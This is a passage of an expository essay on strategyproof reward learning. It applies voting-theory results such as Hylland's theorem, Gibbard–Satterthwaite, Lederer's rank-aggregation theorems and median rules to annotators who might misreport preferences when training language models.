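Dutta and colleagues first consider two people, Ana and Ben, who have different favourite responses, and one of whom likes the other's favourite almost as much as their own. Almost all the probability must then go to the two favourites. Otherwise the nearly indifferent person could do better by pretending to agree with the other, which would make the other's favourite certain. Dutta and colleagues also show that the split is always the same, λ for Ana's favourite and 1 − λ for Ben's, whichever responses those are.

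Now imagine that Ana's true favourite is C, that A is a very close second and that B is worth nothing to her. Ben still puts B first and C close behind. If Ana is honest, she gets C with probability λ and B otherwise. If she pretends that A is her favourite and C a close second, she gets A or C with probability a + c. Honesty is best only if

λ ≥ a + c.

The same argument with the roles reversed gives

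1 − λ ≥ b + c.

Adding these inequalities, which are exact in the limit as the close seconds approach ties, gives 1 ≥ a + b + 2c. Since a + b + c = 1, c must be zero. C also gets no probability when Ana and Ben like it less, because under a strategyproof rule, raising the reported utility of one response never lowers its probability.

A person who wants C can get a better outcome by pretending that C would be a concession than by reporting their true preferences. The only way to remove this incentive is to stop rewarding concessions.

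Hylland's theorem depends on the requirement to respect a shared favourite. Without it, a rule could let Ana choose between C for certain and an even chance of A or B, and her honest choice would depend on how strong her preferences are. Van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà, in *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, present a large class of strategyproof rules for people who compare lotteries by expected utility. But any such rule that isn't a random dictatorship must sometimes fail to guarantee a response that everybody likes best. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) finds that random dictatorship is also the only unanimous and strategyproof option in a related setting.

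The proof also relies on allowing people to be almost indifferent between two responses. Dutta and colleagues show that compromises become possible if differences in utility can't be arbitrarily small. They scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and assume that any two different utilities are at least η apart. In their example with two people and three alternatives, the compromise can get a probability of up to η/(1 + η), which is 20 percent when η is 0.25 and approaches zero as η does.

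Lederer reaches a similar conclusion for rules based on rankings. If every voter prefers their favourite to their second choice by at least as much as they prefer their second choice to their worst, a strategyproof rule can always choose a response that all but one voter rank first. If voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two, no efficient strategyproof rule can guarantee much more than a 60 percent chance of selection to a response that 60 of 100 voters rank first. The second case is probably more realistic for language models, because their best responses to a prompt are often slight rewordings of each other.

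Kleine Buening and colleagues base their limit on strategyproof reward learning on the deterministic theorem, and argue that a strategyproof method must act as either a dictatorship or a duple. But their policies may randomise, so mixtures of the two are also possible.

### Does reward learning meet the premises?

Reward learning easily meets the requirement of three or more outcomes, because training can produce an enormous range of policies. Even a developer deciding only two yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model may swear and whether it may give medical advice, has four possible outcomes. If a developer were choosing between just two finished models, it could hold a majority vote and nobody would have a reason to lie.

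The premise that people may have any preferences is much less secure, because linear rewards rule some out. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the classical theorems force random dictatorship only on richer sets of preferences, and that other strategyproof rules are possible with linear rewards.

The room for strategyproof rules depends on which combinations of average features the model can reach. Suppose there are two features and three basic responses, which form a triangle when plotted by their features. A linear reward can then take any values at the three corners, up to a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices. Every policy is a lottery over the corners, so Hylland's theorem applies in full. If the model can instead be cautious or not and brief or not, in any combination, the corners form a square. The rewards at two opposite corners must then have the same sum as the rewards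 at the other two. For example, nobody can rank both "cautious and brief" and "neither" above both of the other options. Restrictions like this make median rules possible, as later sections explain. The number of features alone doesn't determine whether Hylland's theorem applies in full, since a box in any number of dimensions imposes the same kind of restrictions.

The standard pipeline meets the theorem's no-payments premise because annotators' wages do not depend on how their answers change the model. Developers could change this practice, and some researchers have designed payment schemes that would do so, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical.

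The definition of strategyproofness in the first section includes the last premise, that honesty must be best whatever the others report, but one could choose to demand a weaker guarantee. An annotator who can't see anyone else's labels might, for instance, be content if honesty is best on average, given what they expect the others to report. The theorems in this section don't rule out methods that guarantee only that.

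A voting rule receives each ballot as the voter wrote it, but a reward learning method learns about an annotator's weights only through a finite number of noisy labels. Since rewards are linear, annotators care only about the average policy that their weights lead to. A method that is strategyproof for noisy labels therefore defines a strategyproof rule for weight vectors, with the average policy as its outcome.

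But that rule can't quite satisfy Hylland's other condition, that an option everyone likes best must be chosen with certainty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, any set of answers has some chance of occurring, so annotators who all like A best will sometimes produce the labels expected from annotators who all like B best. No method based on the labels can therefore guarantee A for the first group and B for the second. Such misleading labels become rarer as each annotator makes more comparisons, and Hylland's theorem applies in the limit.

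## How much welfare a strategyproof method must give up

A random dictatorship can miss a response that everyone likes almost as much as their own favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this weakness to derive a limit on every strategyproof method. With k annotators who each value their favourite response at about 1, the average reward in some cases falls short of the best achievable by at least (k − 1)/k. They also conclude that the approximation ratio, which is the welfare a method achieves divided by the best achievable welfare in the worst case, is at most 1/k. That is a half for two annotators and one percent for a hundred. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the loss comes from the incentive constraint and not from estimation error.

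The ratio of 1/k is correct, although the published proof has a gap. In practice, the welfare loss depends on how much people dislike each other's favourites and on where zero reward is set.

### Turning an election into a reward-learning problem

The proof relies on theorems about voting, so it has to show that any election can be rewritten as a reward-learning problem. The construction uses one prompt and m responses. The first response has the feature vector (1, 0, 0, …), the second has (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. An annotator's weight vector is then a list of rewards, one for each response, and any such list is allowed under the assumption of linear rewards.

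Each voter's ranking becomes a set of rewards. The first choice is worth 1, the second 1 − δ, and the response in place j, from third place down, δ(m − j), where m is the number of responses and δ is a very small number. With four responses and δ = 0.01, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.

When the reward-learning method is run on these annotators, it picks a response, so it acts as a voting rule. If some voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the matching annotator could gain by answering as someone with that ranking would. So if the method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too, at least for voters with these rewards. The rewards are deliberately extreme. Each annotator finds two responses excellent and the rest nearly worthless, so a rule that picks the wrong response loses almost all the achievable welfare.

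### Methods that don't use chance

If a strategyproof method always picks a single response, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one annotator is a dictator or no more than two responses can ever win.

Suppose there are four annotators and Ana is the dictator. She ranks the responses A, B, C, D, and the other three rank them B, C, D, A.

| Response | Ana's reward | Reward of each of the other three | Average |
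|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9975 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.745 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |

The method picks A and loses about 0.75 per person compared with B. As δ shrinks, the loss approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 3/4 here.

If only A and B can ever win, the method fails when all four annotators put C first and D second. Everyone then gets at most 0.01 when they could have had 1. This step needs at least four responses. (The paper's proof asks for k ≥ 4 here, but the number that matters is m.)

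A strategyproof method that doesn't use chance can't avoid this limit by considering how strongly people feel. With everyone else's answers fixed, suppose two of Ana's possible reports contain the same ranking but lead to different responses. She would always submit the report that produces the response she prefers, however strong her preferences really are. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) makes the same observation about rules for allocating goods, and notes that the matter is less straightforward when the outcomes are lotteries.

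### Methods that use chance

For methods that randomise, the proof uses a case in which every annotator has a different favourite but the same second choice. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carol and Dan favour A, B, C and D respectively, and S is everyone's second choice. With δ close to zero, each annotator values their own favourite at 1, S at 0.99 and everything else at about 0. The average reward is 0.99 for S and about 0.25 for each favourite. A random dictatorship never picks S, so it gets about 0.25. The 1,000 voters in the example from Dutta and colleagues have preferences of the same form, and there the ratio could be as low as one in a thousand.

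A duple might do better by luck, since S could be one of its two responses. The proof therefore includes a large number K of responses that could serve as S. Each duple covers only two responses, so the duples together give at least one candidate a probability of at most 2/K, and the proof takes that candidate as S. With K = 100, a mixture of dictatorships and duples picks S at most 2 percent of the time, and its average reward is at most about 0.265.

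The gap is that Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duples, but Gibbard's theorem for ranked ballots also allows other one-person rules. One such rule draws an annotator at random and then picks between that person's top two responses by coin toss. No annotator can gain by lying. In the example with four annotators, this rule picks S half the time, for an average reward of about 0.62, so the example doesn't show that every strategyproof method must do badly.

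The proof works with a longer list of responses, using an argument from Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (2013). Suppose Ana likes 99 responses slightly more than S, and each of the 99 is worth nearly 1 to her and nothing to anyone else. Ben, Carol and Dan each have 99 such responses of their own. With a language model, these could plausibly be 99 rewordings of each person's favourite answer.

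A method might favour S, so we average it over every way of assigning the 397 responses to these roles. The averaged method treats all responses alike and is still strategyproof. If it draws Ana, it can't pick S more often than any response she ranks higher, since otherwise she could gain by swapping the two on her ballot. S is therefore picked at most once in 100 draws. Duples do no better, since they include S at most 2 times in 397. The average reward is at most about 0.26, and it approaches 0.25 as the lists get longer. The loss of (k − 1)/k therefore holds for all strategyproof rules based on rankings, provided there are many more responses than annotators.

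### Methods that use strength of preference

The published proof has a second problem, because a reward-learning method can also use the size of people's rewards. The proof turns each ranking into one particular set of rewards, so it shows only that the resulting voting rule is strategyproof for people with exactly those rewards. Gibbard's theorem for ranked ballots assumes strategyproofness for every utility function that fits a ranking, as *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) explains.

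Strategyproof rules that use intensities do exist. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe one by Feige and Tennenholtz for three responses, called the quadratic lottery. It draws an annotator at random, whose rewards run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, with the middle one worth α. It then picks

- the best with probability (4 − α²)/6,
- the middle one with probability (1 + 2α)/6,
- the worst with probability (1 − α)²/6.

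If the annotator's true value for the middle response is u and they report α, their expected reward is (4 − α² + u + 2uα)/6, which is highest when α = u. Overstating u makes the middle response more likely, but it lowers the chance of the best response by enough to reduce the expected reward. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mix this lottery with random dictatorship and get a worst-case ratio above 0.660 with three responses and many voters, when everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1. No strategyproof rule based on rankings can exceed 0.641 in the same setting. We therefore can't assume that a theorem about rankings covers these methods.

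The other theorems from the previous section don't close this gap either. The published proof cites Gibbard's 1978 theorem, which covers procedures with finitely many actions, but an annotator in this model chooses from infinitely many weight vectors. Hylland's theorem covers reports of intensity and leaves only random dictatorships, whose loss the case with four favourites already shows. But it assumes that a shared favourite always wins and, as *Mechanism design and voting rules* (2014) states it, that a response everyone ranks last never wins. The quadratic lottery gives a shared favourite a probability of at most two thirds, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nor does it apply to those rules from van der Stel and colleagues that don't guarantee that a shared favourite wins. In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues still listed as an open problem the full characterisation of strategyproof rules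 for people who maximise expected utility.

The ratio of 1/k can be proved without any characterisation. Suppose each of the four annotators values a different response at 0.01 and every other response at 0. The probabilities of these four responses add up to at most 1, so at least one of the responses, say Ana's, has a probability of at most 1/4.

If Ana's reward for A rises from 0.01 to 1 and everyone else's rewards stay the same, the probability that the method picks A can't change. If it rose, Ana would gain by claiming 1 when her true reward was 0.01, and if it fell, she would gain by claiming 0.01 when her true reward was 1. A is now the best response, with a total reward of 1. The method still picks A with probability at most 1/4, and every other response has a total reward of at most 0.01, so the method's expected total is at most 0.2575. Replacing 0.01 with ever smaller numbers brings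 this bound toward 1/4 of the best total, and the same argument gives 1/k for k annotators.

The argument works for any number of noisy labels, because the probability of A can be averaged over the noise. But it gives a weaker result for the absolute loss. In this example the best average reward is only 0.25, since three of the four annotators barely care, and the method loses about 0.19 per person instead of 0.75. To get a loss of (k − 1)/k per person this way, Ana's reward for A would have to be about k. So for methods that use intensities, the result for the ratio holds, but the loss of (k − 1)/k depends on how large rewards can be.

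### What random dictatorship guarantees

A random dictatorship with equal chances achieves the ratio of 1/k whenever rewards are never negative. Let πᵢ be annotator i's ideal policy and π* the policy with the highest welfare. The welfare of the random dictatorship is

(1/k) Σᵢ W(πᵢ) = (1/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Jⱼ(πᵢ).

The double sum includes what each annotator gets from their own ideal policy and what they get from everyone else's. Since rewards aren't negative, dropping the second kind of term can't increase the sum, so the welfare is at least

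(1/k²) Σᵢ Jᵢ(πᵢ) ≥ (1/k²) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π*) = (1/k) W(π*).

The inequality holds because no annotator prefers π*, the welfare-maximising policy, to their own ideal policy. It means that each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting a policy at least as good for them as π*.

So no strategyproof method has a better worst-case ratio than random dictatorship, as long as there are at least as many responses as annotators. With fewer responses, a method that ignores the labels and picks one of the m responses at random has a better ratio. It picks the best response with probability 1/m, so its ratio is at least 1/m. The argument about Ana's reward also shows that no strategyproof method can beat 1/m in that case, if we give m of the annotators one response each and let the rest be indifferent. With 1,000 annotators and three responses, picking at random achieves the best possible ratio, 1/3, without using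 any labels, so the worst-case ratio is a poor guide to which method to use.

The ratio also depends on where zero is set, which comparisons can't determine because they reveal only differences between rewards. In the example with four favourites, random dictatorship gets 0.25 out of a possible 0.99, or about 25 percent. Adding 10 to every reward raises this to 10.25 out of 10.99, or 93 percent, without changing anyone's preferences or the loss of 0.74 per person. The ratio is meaningful only if zero has a definite meaning, such as the reward of each person's worst response.

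### When rewards can be negative

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure rewards relative to a model that chooses at random between the two options in each comparison. People who would be better off with that random model have negative rewards, and the proof of the 1/k guarantee no longer works, because the terms it drops may be negative. They prove that random dictatorship then has no guarantee at all. Whatever chances it gives to each person, there are preferences for which it achieves as small a fraction of the best welfare as one likes. (The result requires that policies can vary in at least two dimensions and that welfare doesn't count just one person.)

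Suppose, for example, that a model's average levels of detail and formality can be set independently, each anywhere from −1 to 1. The first of two annotators has weights (1.1, 0.9), and the second has weights (−0.9, −1.1).

| Policy (detail, formality) | First annotator's reward | Second annotator's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the first annotator's ideal | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1), the second annotator's ideal | −2 | 2 | 0 |
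| (1, −1), the best for welfare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The annotators disagree about both features, but the first cares slightly more about detail and the second slightly more about formality. The best policy follows each annotator on the feature they care about more. A random dictatorship never does this, and its welfare is 0 however likely each annotator is to be drawn. If they are equally likely to be drawn, both have an expected utility of 0 and would prefer the best policy.

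The ratio overstates the loss. Each person's reward can range from −2 to 2, and the loss is only 0.2. If we add 2 to every reward, so that none is negative, random dictatorship achieves 2 out of 2.2. Like the example, the general proof gives people strong preferences that cancel out in the average, plus a tiny preference that they all share. The best achievable welfare, which is the ratio's denominator, is therefore close to zero, so even a small loss lowers the ratio sharply.

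Random dictatorship can also fail more seriously, by producing negative welfare. Suppose there is a single feature, and one annotator gives it a weight of 10 while nine give it −1. The average weight is 0.1, so the best policy sets the feature to 1 and has a welfare of 0.1. Random dictatorship sets it to −1 nine times out of ten, for an average level of −0.8 and a welfare of −0.08. The group would be better off with a model that ignored the feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the same intuition for their result, which is that the method follows the weak preferences of a large majority even when this greatly harms a few people who care a lot.

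They also prove a limit on the absolute loss. Let D be the greatest distance between the average features of any two achievable policies. If each person is equally likely to be drawn, the loss is at most

D × (average distance between an annotator's weights and the group's average weights).

The limit follows from comparing the best policy with annotator i's ideal one. If the group's weights were the same as i's, i's ideal policy would be at least as good, so any loss must come from the difference between the two weight vectors, multiplied by the difference between the two policies. The limit is loose when people disagree strongly. In the example with detail and formality, it allows a loss of 4, while the actual loss is 0.2. But it does guarantee that the loss is small when everyone's weights are close.

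### Earlier results for voting

Computer scientists came up with judging strategyproof methods by a worst-case ratio, and had already applied it to methods with payments and to some without. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) studied well-known voting rules that elect the alternative with the highest score, and asked how close to that score a strategyproof lottery can get on average. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen later asked the same about welfare, with each voter's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the best worst-case ratios for rules based on rankings, with m alternatives and enough voters.

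| Target | Best possible ratio | Method that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| First-place votes | proportional to 1/√m | random dictatorship |
| Borda score | slightly above 1/2 | choose in proportion to Borda score |
| Copeland score (head-to-head wins) | slightly above 1/2 | majority vote between two random alternatives |
| Welfare, rewards rescaled | at most proportional to m^(−2/3) | mix a random alternative with one from a random voter's top √m |

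The Borda result is the most relevant to reward learning, because the standard pipeline ranks responses by their Borda score. The Borda lottery from the previous section is a strategyproof substitute, but in the worst case its average score is barely more than half the highest score, and picking a response at random already achieves half.

In Procaccia's proof, one alternative is placed near the top of every ballot, at a random position, and the others are rotated so that each is high on some ballots and low on others. With enough alternatives, the first one scores close to the maximum, while the rest score about half that. The ballots together show which alternative is best. But a one-person rule uses only one ballot, on which the best alternative looks like any other near the top, and a duple chooses between only two alternatives. As in the earlier examples, strategyproof rules lose welfare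 because they can't combine enough ballots to find a response with broad support.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that their mixture always achieves at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best possible welfare. They report that Lee later found a strategyproof rule that matches the limit of m^(−2/3), up to a constant factor. These ratios depend on the number of alternatives and don't fall towards zero as more voters join. With three alternatives and many voters, random dictatorship gets about half of the best welfare, although 1/k is close to zero. The 1/k limit doesn't apply here because its proof needs annotators who hardly care about any response, and rescaling rules them out by making everyone's favourite worth 1.

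Rescaling also reopens the question of how much a strategyproof rule can gain by using intensities. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no strategyproof rule, even one that uses them, can guarantee a ratio above 0.94. They knew of no such rule that does better than their own as m grows, so the best achievable ratio could be anywhere in the very wide range between their rule's ratio and 0.94.

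### Typical losses

A ratio of 1/k requires an extreme kind of disagreement, in which each person's favourite is worthless to everyone else. Suppose instead that people always get at least a share s of their highest possible reward when someone else's ideal policy is chosen. If rewards aren't negative, we can keep the terms that the earlier proof dropped, and random dictatorship then has a ratio of at least

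1/k + (1 − 1/k) × s.

With 1,000 annotators and s = 1/2, this is just over 50 percent, compared with the 0.1 percent that the worst case allows. Adding annotators now hardly changes the result. What matters is s, which depends on the people and the prompts, and no theorem gives its value. For most factual questions it is probably close to 1, because a good answer is good for nearly everybody. It could be much lower for political questions, or where people want the model to refuse. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses on four datasets of real preferences.

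The ratio also compares strategyproof methods with the best policy for people's true rewards, which no method may reach in practice. A method that maximises average reported reward finds this policy if everyone is honest, but one liar can sometimes reduce welfare to almost nothing, as an earlier example showed. A developer has to compare the welfare lost by using a strategyproof method with the welfare lost to lies under the alternative. The loss from lies depends on how many annotators would lie. If few would, giving up half of the achievable welfare to remove the incentive would not be worthwhile.

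In the proof of the 1/k limit, each response has its own feature. When a developer can set the features independently, as with detail and formality, random dictatorship can still do badly, but other strategyproof methods are available.

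## When the output is a full ranking instead of one winner

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner. A reward model scores every response, so it ranks them all, even when the labels contain no consistent order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. In a Bradley–Terry model, matching each result requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, but the gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same reward.

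With four or more responses, it is mostly impossible to turn people's rankings into a group ranking without giving anyone a reason to lie. This is true even though a ranking leaves room for compromise that a single winner doesn't, since Ana can get her way on some pairs of responses and Ben on others.

### Which ranking is closer

Whether a person gains by lying depends on how they compare rankings. Most work on this question assumes that people prefer rankings closer to their own by Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Suppose Ana's true ranking is ABC. BAC and ACB each reverse one pair, so both are at distance 1 and she is indifferent between them. CAB puts C above both A and B, so it is at distance 2 and she likes it less. She likes the full reversal, CBA, least, at distance 3.

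Four responses have 24 possible rankings. If people could have any preferences over those 24 outcomes, the only strategyproof rules would be dictatorships, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under the Kemeny assumption, a person's ranking of the responses determines how they compare all 24 outcomes. This allows far fewer preferences than the theorem assumes, so other strategyproof rules might exist.

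The Kemeny rule, an obvious candidate, picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's ballots. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) gives an example where the rule is not strategyproof. Five annotators rank four responses ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The rule picks DABC, which has a total distance of 13 from the ballots and a distance of 4 from the fourth annotator's ranking, BCDA. If that annotator reports CBDA instead, three rankings tie at a total of 13. One of them is CDAB, which wins if the rule breaks ties in favour of C. Its distance from the fourth annotator's true ranking is only 3, so the annotator gets a closer result by misreporting.

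### Lederer's theorems

Lederer's main theorem concerns rules with two modest properties. The rule treats all annotators alike, and whenever everyone ranks one response above another, so does the output. With k annotators and m responses, no such rule is strategyproof in the Kemeny sense if

- m ≥ 5 and k is even, or
- m = 4 and k is a multiple of 4.

Common summaries omit the conditions on k, but these conditions matter in small cases. For four responses and three or five annotators, Lederer used a computer search to find rules that meet all the requirements. For five or more responses and an odd number of annotators, it is not known whether such rules exist. None do if the output must also follow any preference shared by all but one annotator. This added requirement is mild in a large group, since a rule that followed one annotator over 1,000 others would be hard to defend.

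The proof starts from two cases settled by computer, one with five responses and two annotators and the other with four of each. The first case has 120 possible rankings and 14,400 combinations of ballots. Lederer wrote the requirements as a logical formula that can be satisfied only if a suitable rule exists. The formula has 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses, and a standard solver showed in less than a minute that it can't be satisfied.

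Two short arguments extend these cases to more responses and more annotators. Suppose a suitable rule existed for six responses and two annotators. We could take any two ballots over five responses, add a sixth response at the bottom of both, apply the rule and delete the sixth from the result. Since both annotators put it last, it also comes last in the output and doesn't affect anyone's distances. This would give a suitable rule for five responses, which the computer has ruled out. A suitable rule for four annotators would also give one for two, by counting each ballot twice. If one of the two annotators could gain by lying, we could switch that annotator's two copies to the lie one at a time, and at least one copy would gain from its switch, which a suitable rule doesn't allow.

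Nobody has found a short proof of the cases settled by computer. Lederer's smallest proof, for five responses and two annotators, involves roughly 200 combinations of ballots. It takes more than 20 pages and uses strategyproofness over 3,000 times. Eberl and Lederer (2026) therefore checked the whole theorem, including the extensions, with the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry is in the Archive of Formal Proofs under the same title as Lederer's paper.

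A companion theorem replaces the two properties with one, majority-consistency. If the majority's choices on all the pairs form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking. With four responses and three or more annotators, no majority-consistent rule is strategyproof. With more than four responses, the proof covers 9, 11, 13 and 15 annotators and every number from 17 up.

Lederer proves a version of this by hand, using two sets of nine ballots that differ only in one annotator's ranking. The majorities don't form a ranking in either set, so the property doesn't directly fix the output. But slightly changing any one of several ballots does produce a majority ranking, and no annotator may gain by making such a change. These constraints leave ADCB as the only possible output for the first set and DCBA for the second. In the first set, the annotator whose ballot differs reports their true ranking,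 DBAC. If they swap A and C on their ballot, the output moves from distance 3 to distance 2 from the true ranking.

The companion theorem matters for developers who keep only the majority's label for each pair. As an earlier section explained, this turns the fit into Copeland's rule, which is majority-consistent. Dong and colleagues also describe how Hollender and Kraiczy reweight the Bradley–Terry loss to make the learned reward follow pairwise majorities. If annotators may hold any ranking and the reward model can express any ranking, such methods can't be strategyproof in the Kemeny sense with at least four responses and three annotators.

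### How much a lie can gain

A rule that is only slightly manipulable might be good enough, since an annotator has to learn how others will answer before a lie is worth trying. Lederer measures how manipulable a rule is by its incentive ratio. An annotator's utility is the number of pairs on which the output agrees with their true ranking. The incentive ratio is the utility from lying divided by the utility from honesty, in the worst case over all ballots and any number of annotators. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof.

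| Rule | What it orders responses by | Incentive ratio (m ≥ 4) | With 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional scoring, including Borda | total points for places on ballots | unbounded | unbounded |
| Kemeny | smallest total distance from the ballots | between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | 35 to 45 |
| Squared Kemeny | smallest total squared distance | m(m − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | worst place on any ballot | m − 2 | 8 |

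Ten responses form 45 pairs. Under the Kemeny rule, an annotator who agrees with the output on just one pair can sometimes raise that to 35 pairs by swapping two neighbouring responses on their ballot. This only happens when two very different rankings are almost tied, so it's probably rare.

The positional scoring result is the one relevant to the standard pipeline, because an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by Borda score. Suppose two annotators rank four responses DCBA and a third ranks them ABCD. With three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, D has 6 points, C has 5, B has 4 and A has 3. The reward model therefore ranks them DCBA, the exact reverse of the third annotator's ranking.

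If the third annotator instead reports CABD, C rises to 7 points and the order becomes CDBA. The annotator now agrees with the output on one pair instead of none, so the ratio is infinite. The gain is small, but C has replaced D, this annotator's least favourite response, at the top. An annotator whose ranking has been completely reversed also has nothing to lose by misreporting. Lederer proves that under the Kemeny rule, an annotator who agrees with the output on no pair can't change it at all.

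Gains under Borda can also be large in absolute terms. Suppose ten responses are tied and the tie-break reverses Ana's ranking. If she moves her favourite from first place to sixth, her second to sixth choices gain a point each and overtake her bottom four. She then agrees with the output on 20 of the 45 pairs, up from none, although her favourite comes last.

The Minimal Compromise rule has the lowest ratio in the table, and Lederer proves that this is the best possible ratio for rules that score each response by how often it appears in each place and that respect unanimous preferences. I would not read that as a recommendation to use the rule for reward learning.

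With many annotators, every response is likely to be somebody's last choice. All the responses then tie, and the tie-break determines the ranking. Annotators gain little by lying partly because their ballots have little effect on the output.

The outlook is better when a few annotators rank many responses. Lederer points to Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule which guarantees that the output ranking agrees with each of k annotators on about 1/k of the pairs. With three annotators and 20 responses, the output agrees with each annotator on at least 63 of the 190 pairs, so no annotator can do much more than triple their utility by lying.

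### From the ranking to the trained policy

These results assume that annotators care about the ranking itself, but they care about what the trained model does. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy with those properties.

One difficulty is that the Kemeny distance counts all pairs equally. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, illustrate this with a department that ranks three job candidates and hires the highest-ranked one who is available. By this measure, a professor whose own ranking is ABC should be indifferent between BAC and ACB, which are both at distance 1. But ACB gives the professor a better hire if all three candidates are available, or only A and B. BAC is better only if just B and C are available. *A class of dissimilarity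 semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) develops distances that compare rankings by the choices they lead to.

A developer who samples several responses and shows the user the one with the highest reward is in much the same position as the department. Training with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model goes further, putting nearly all the probability on the top response. Annotators then care almost entirely about first place, and the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Lederer describes a family of utilities that ranges from counting only the top response to counting all pairs equally. Impossibility theorems hold at both ends, but it is not known whether attractive strategyproof rules exist in between.

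With a stronger penalty, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. If the starting model produces three responses equally often and τ is 1, rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 give the first response a probability of 49 percent. Rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 keep the same order but raise that probability to 78 percent. An annotator who likes only the first response would therefore have reason to lie to turn the first set of rewards into the second, and a guarantee based on Kemeny distance wouldn't prevent it. Conversely, a lie that only rearranges responses the model almost never gives can count as a gain in Kemeny distance but make no practical difference. The earlier theorems about lotteries apply more directly to the policy itself.

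### What remains possible

With three responses, the Kemeny rule with a suitable tie-break is strategyproof, treats annotators alike and is majority-consistent. Athanasoglou and colleagues also used a computer to find a strategyproof rule for two annotators and four responses that treats the annotators alike and respects their shared preferences. This rule places one response, chosen in advance, as low as those shared preferences allow, which would be hard to justify to anyone who likes it.

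More strategyproof rules are possible if annotators don't have to be treated equally. Athanasoglou and colleagues describe "semi-dictator" rules, which follow one person's ranking except at certain positions. Suppose Ana is the semi-dictator and ranks five responses ABCDE. The rule might let Ben decide the order of her top two and of her bottom two, while C stays third. Neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying about their preferences.

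The pairs that Ben decides must be separated by at least one response. If he decided the order of Ana's first and second choices and of her third and fourth, Ana could gain by misreporting. For example, if her ranking were ABCDE and his were BADCE, honest reports would produce BADCE, at distance 2 from her ranking. If she reported ACBDE instead, Ben would decide between A and C and between B and D. He agrees with her reported order on both, so the output would be ACBDE, at distance 1 from her true ranking.

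Bossert and Sprumont's *Strategy-proof preference aggregation* (2014) proposes a weaker requirement, that a lie never produces a ranking between the liar's true ranking and the output from an honest report. A ranking is between two others if it keeps every pair on which they agree, so a lie that violates this requirement gains some pairs without losing any. The Kemeny rule meets this requirement for any number of responses. In the example with five annotators, the liar gained two pairs but lost one, the order of B and C, so that lie is not a violation. Athanasoglou's *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria* (2016) argues that the requirement can be too weak and proposes the Kemeny version as a stronger one. The Borda order fails even the weak version, because the annotator who reported CABD gained a pair and lost none.

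As before, randomness helps, because drawing one annotator at random and returning that person's ranking is strategyproof and treats everyone alike. Lederer also suggests restricting which rankings people can hold. Suppose the possible rankings form a line from one ranking to its reverse, with each step swapping one neighbouring pair, as in ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA. The Kemeny distance between two of these rankings is the number of steps between them, so each annotator has a favourite point on the line and likes points less the further they are from it. Lederer expects that versions of the median may be strategyproof in this case.

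## One dimension: single-peaked preferences and the median

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. It no longer applies if the outcomes lie on a line and everyone likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite. In that case, choosing the median of the reported favourites gives nobody a reason to lie.

Suppose a developer must decide how readily a model should refuse risky requests. It lists 20 borderline requests from most to least risky and gives the model a dial with settings from 0 to 20. At setting 5, the model refuses the five riskiest requests and answers the rest. Ben wants the dial at 2, Carol at 5 and Ana at 8.

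Annotators have single-peaked preferences if they have one favourite setting, the peak, and always prefer the nearer of two settings on the same side of it. So Carol must prefer 6 to 9 and 4 to 1, but she may prefer either 3 or 9, because they are on opposite sides of her peak. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, gives the example of someone who wants a project's budget to be as large as possible up to 500, but no larger. This person's preferences are single-peaked even though they prefer a budget of 0 to one of 501.

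The restriction rules out most rankings when there are many settings. With three settings, it excludes only the two rankings that put the middle setting last, but with ten, it leaves 512 of more than 3.6 million.

### The mean and the median

The developer could ask for everyone's peak and set the dial to the mean, which is 5 if all three are honest. But Ana can get her favourite setting by reporting 17, since (2 + 5 + 17)/3 = 8. Ben and Carol can exaggerate too. If they both report 0 and Ana reports 20, the mean is about 6.7 (the model refuses the seventh request two thirds of the time), and nobody can do better by changing their own report. This result is closer to Ana's favourite than the honest mean is, because most of the dial lies above the three peaks, which gives her more room to exaggerate.

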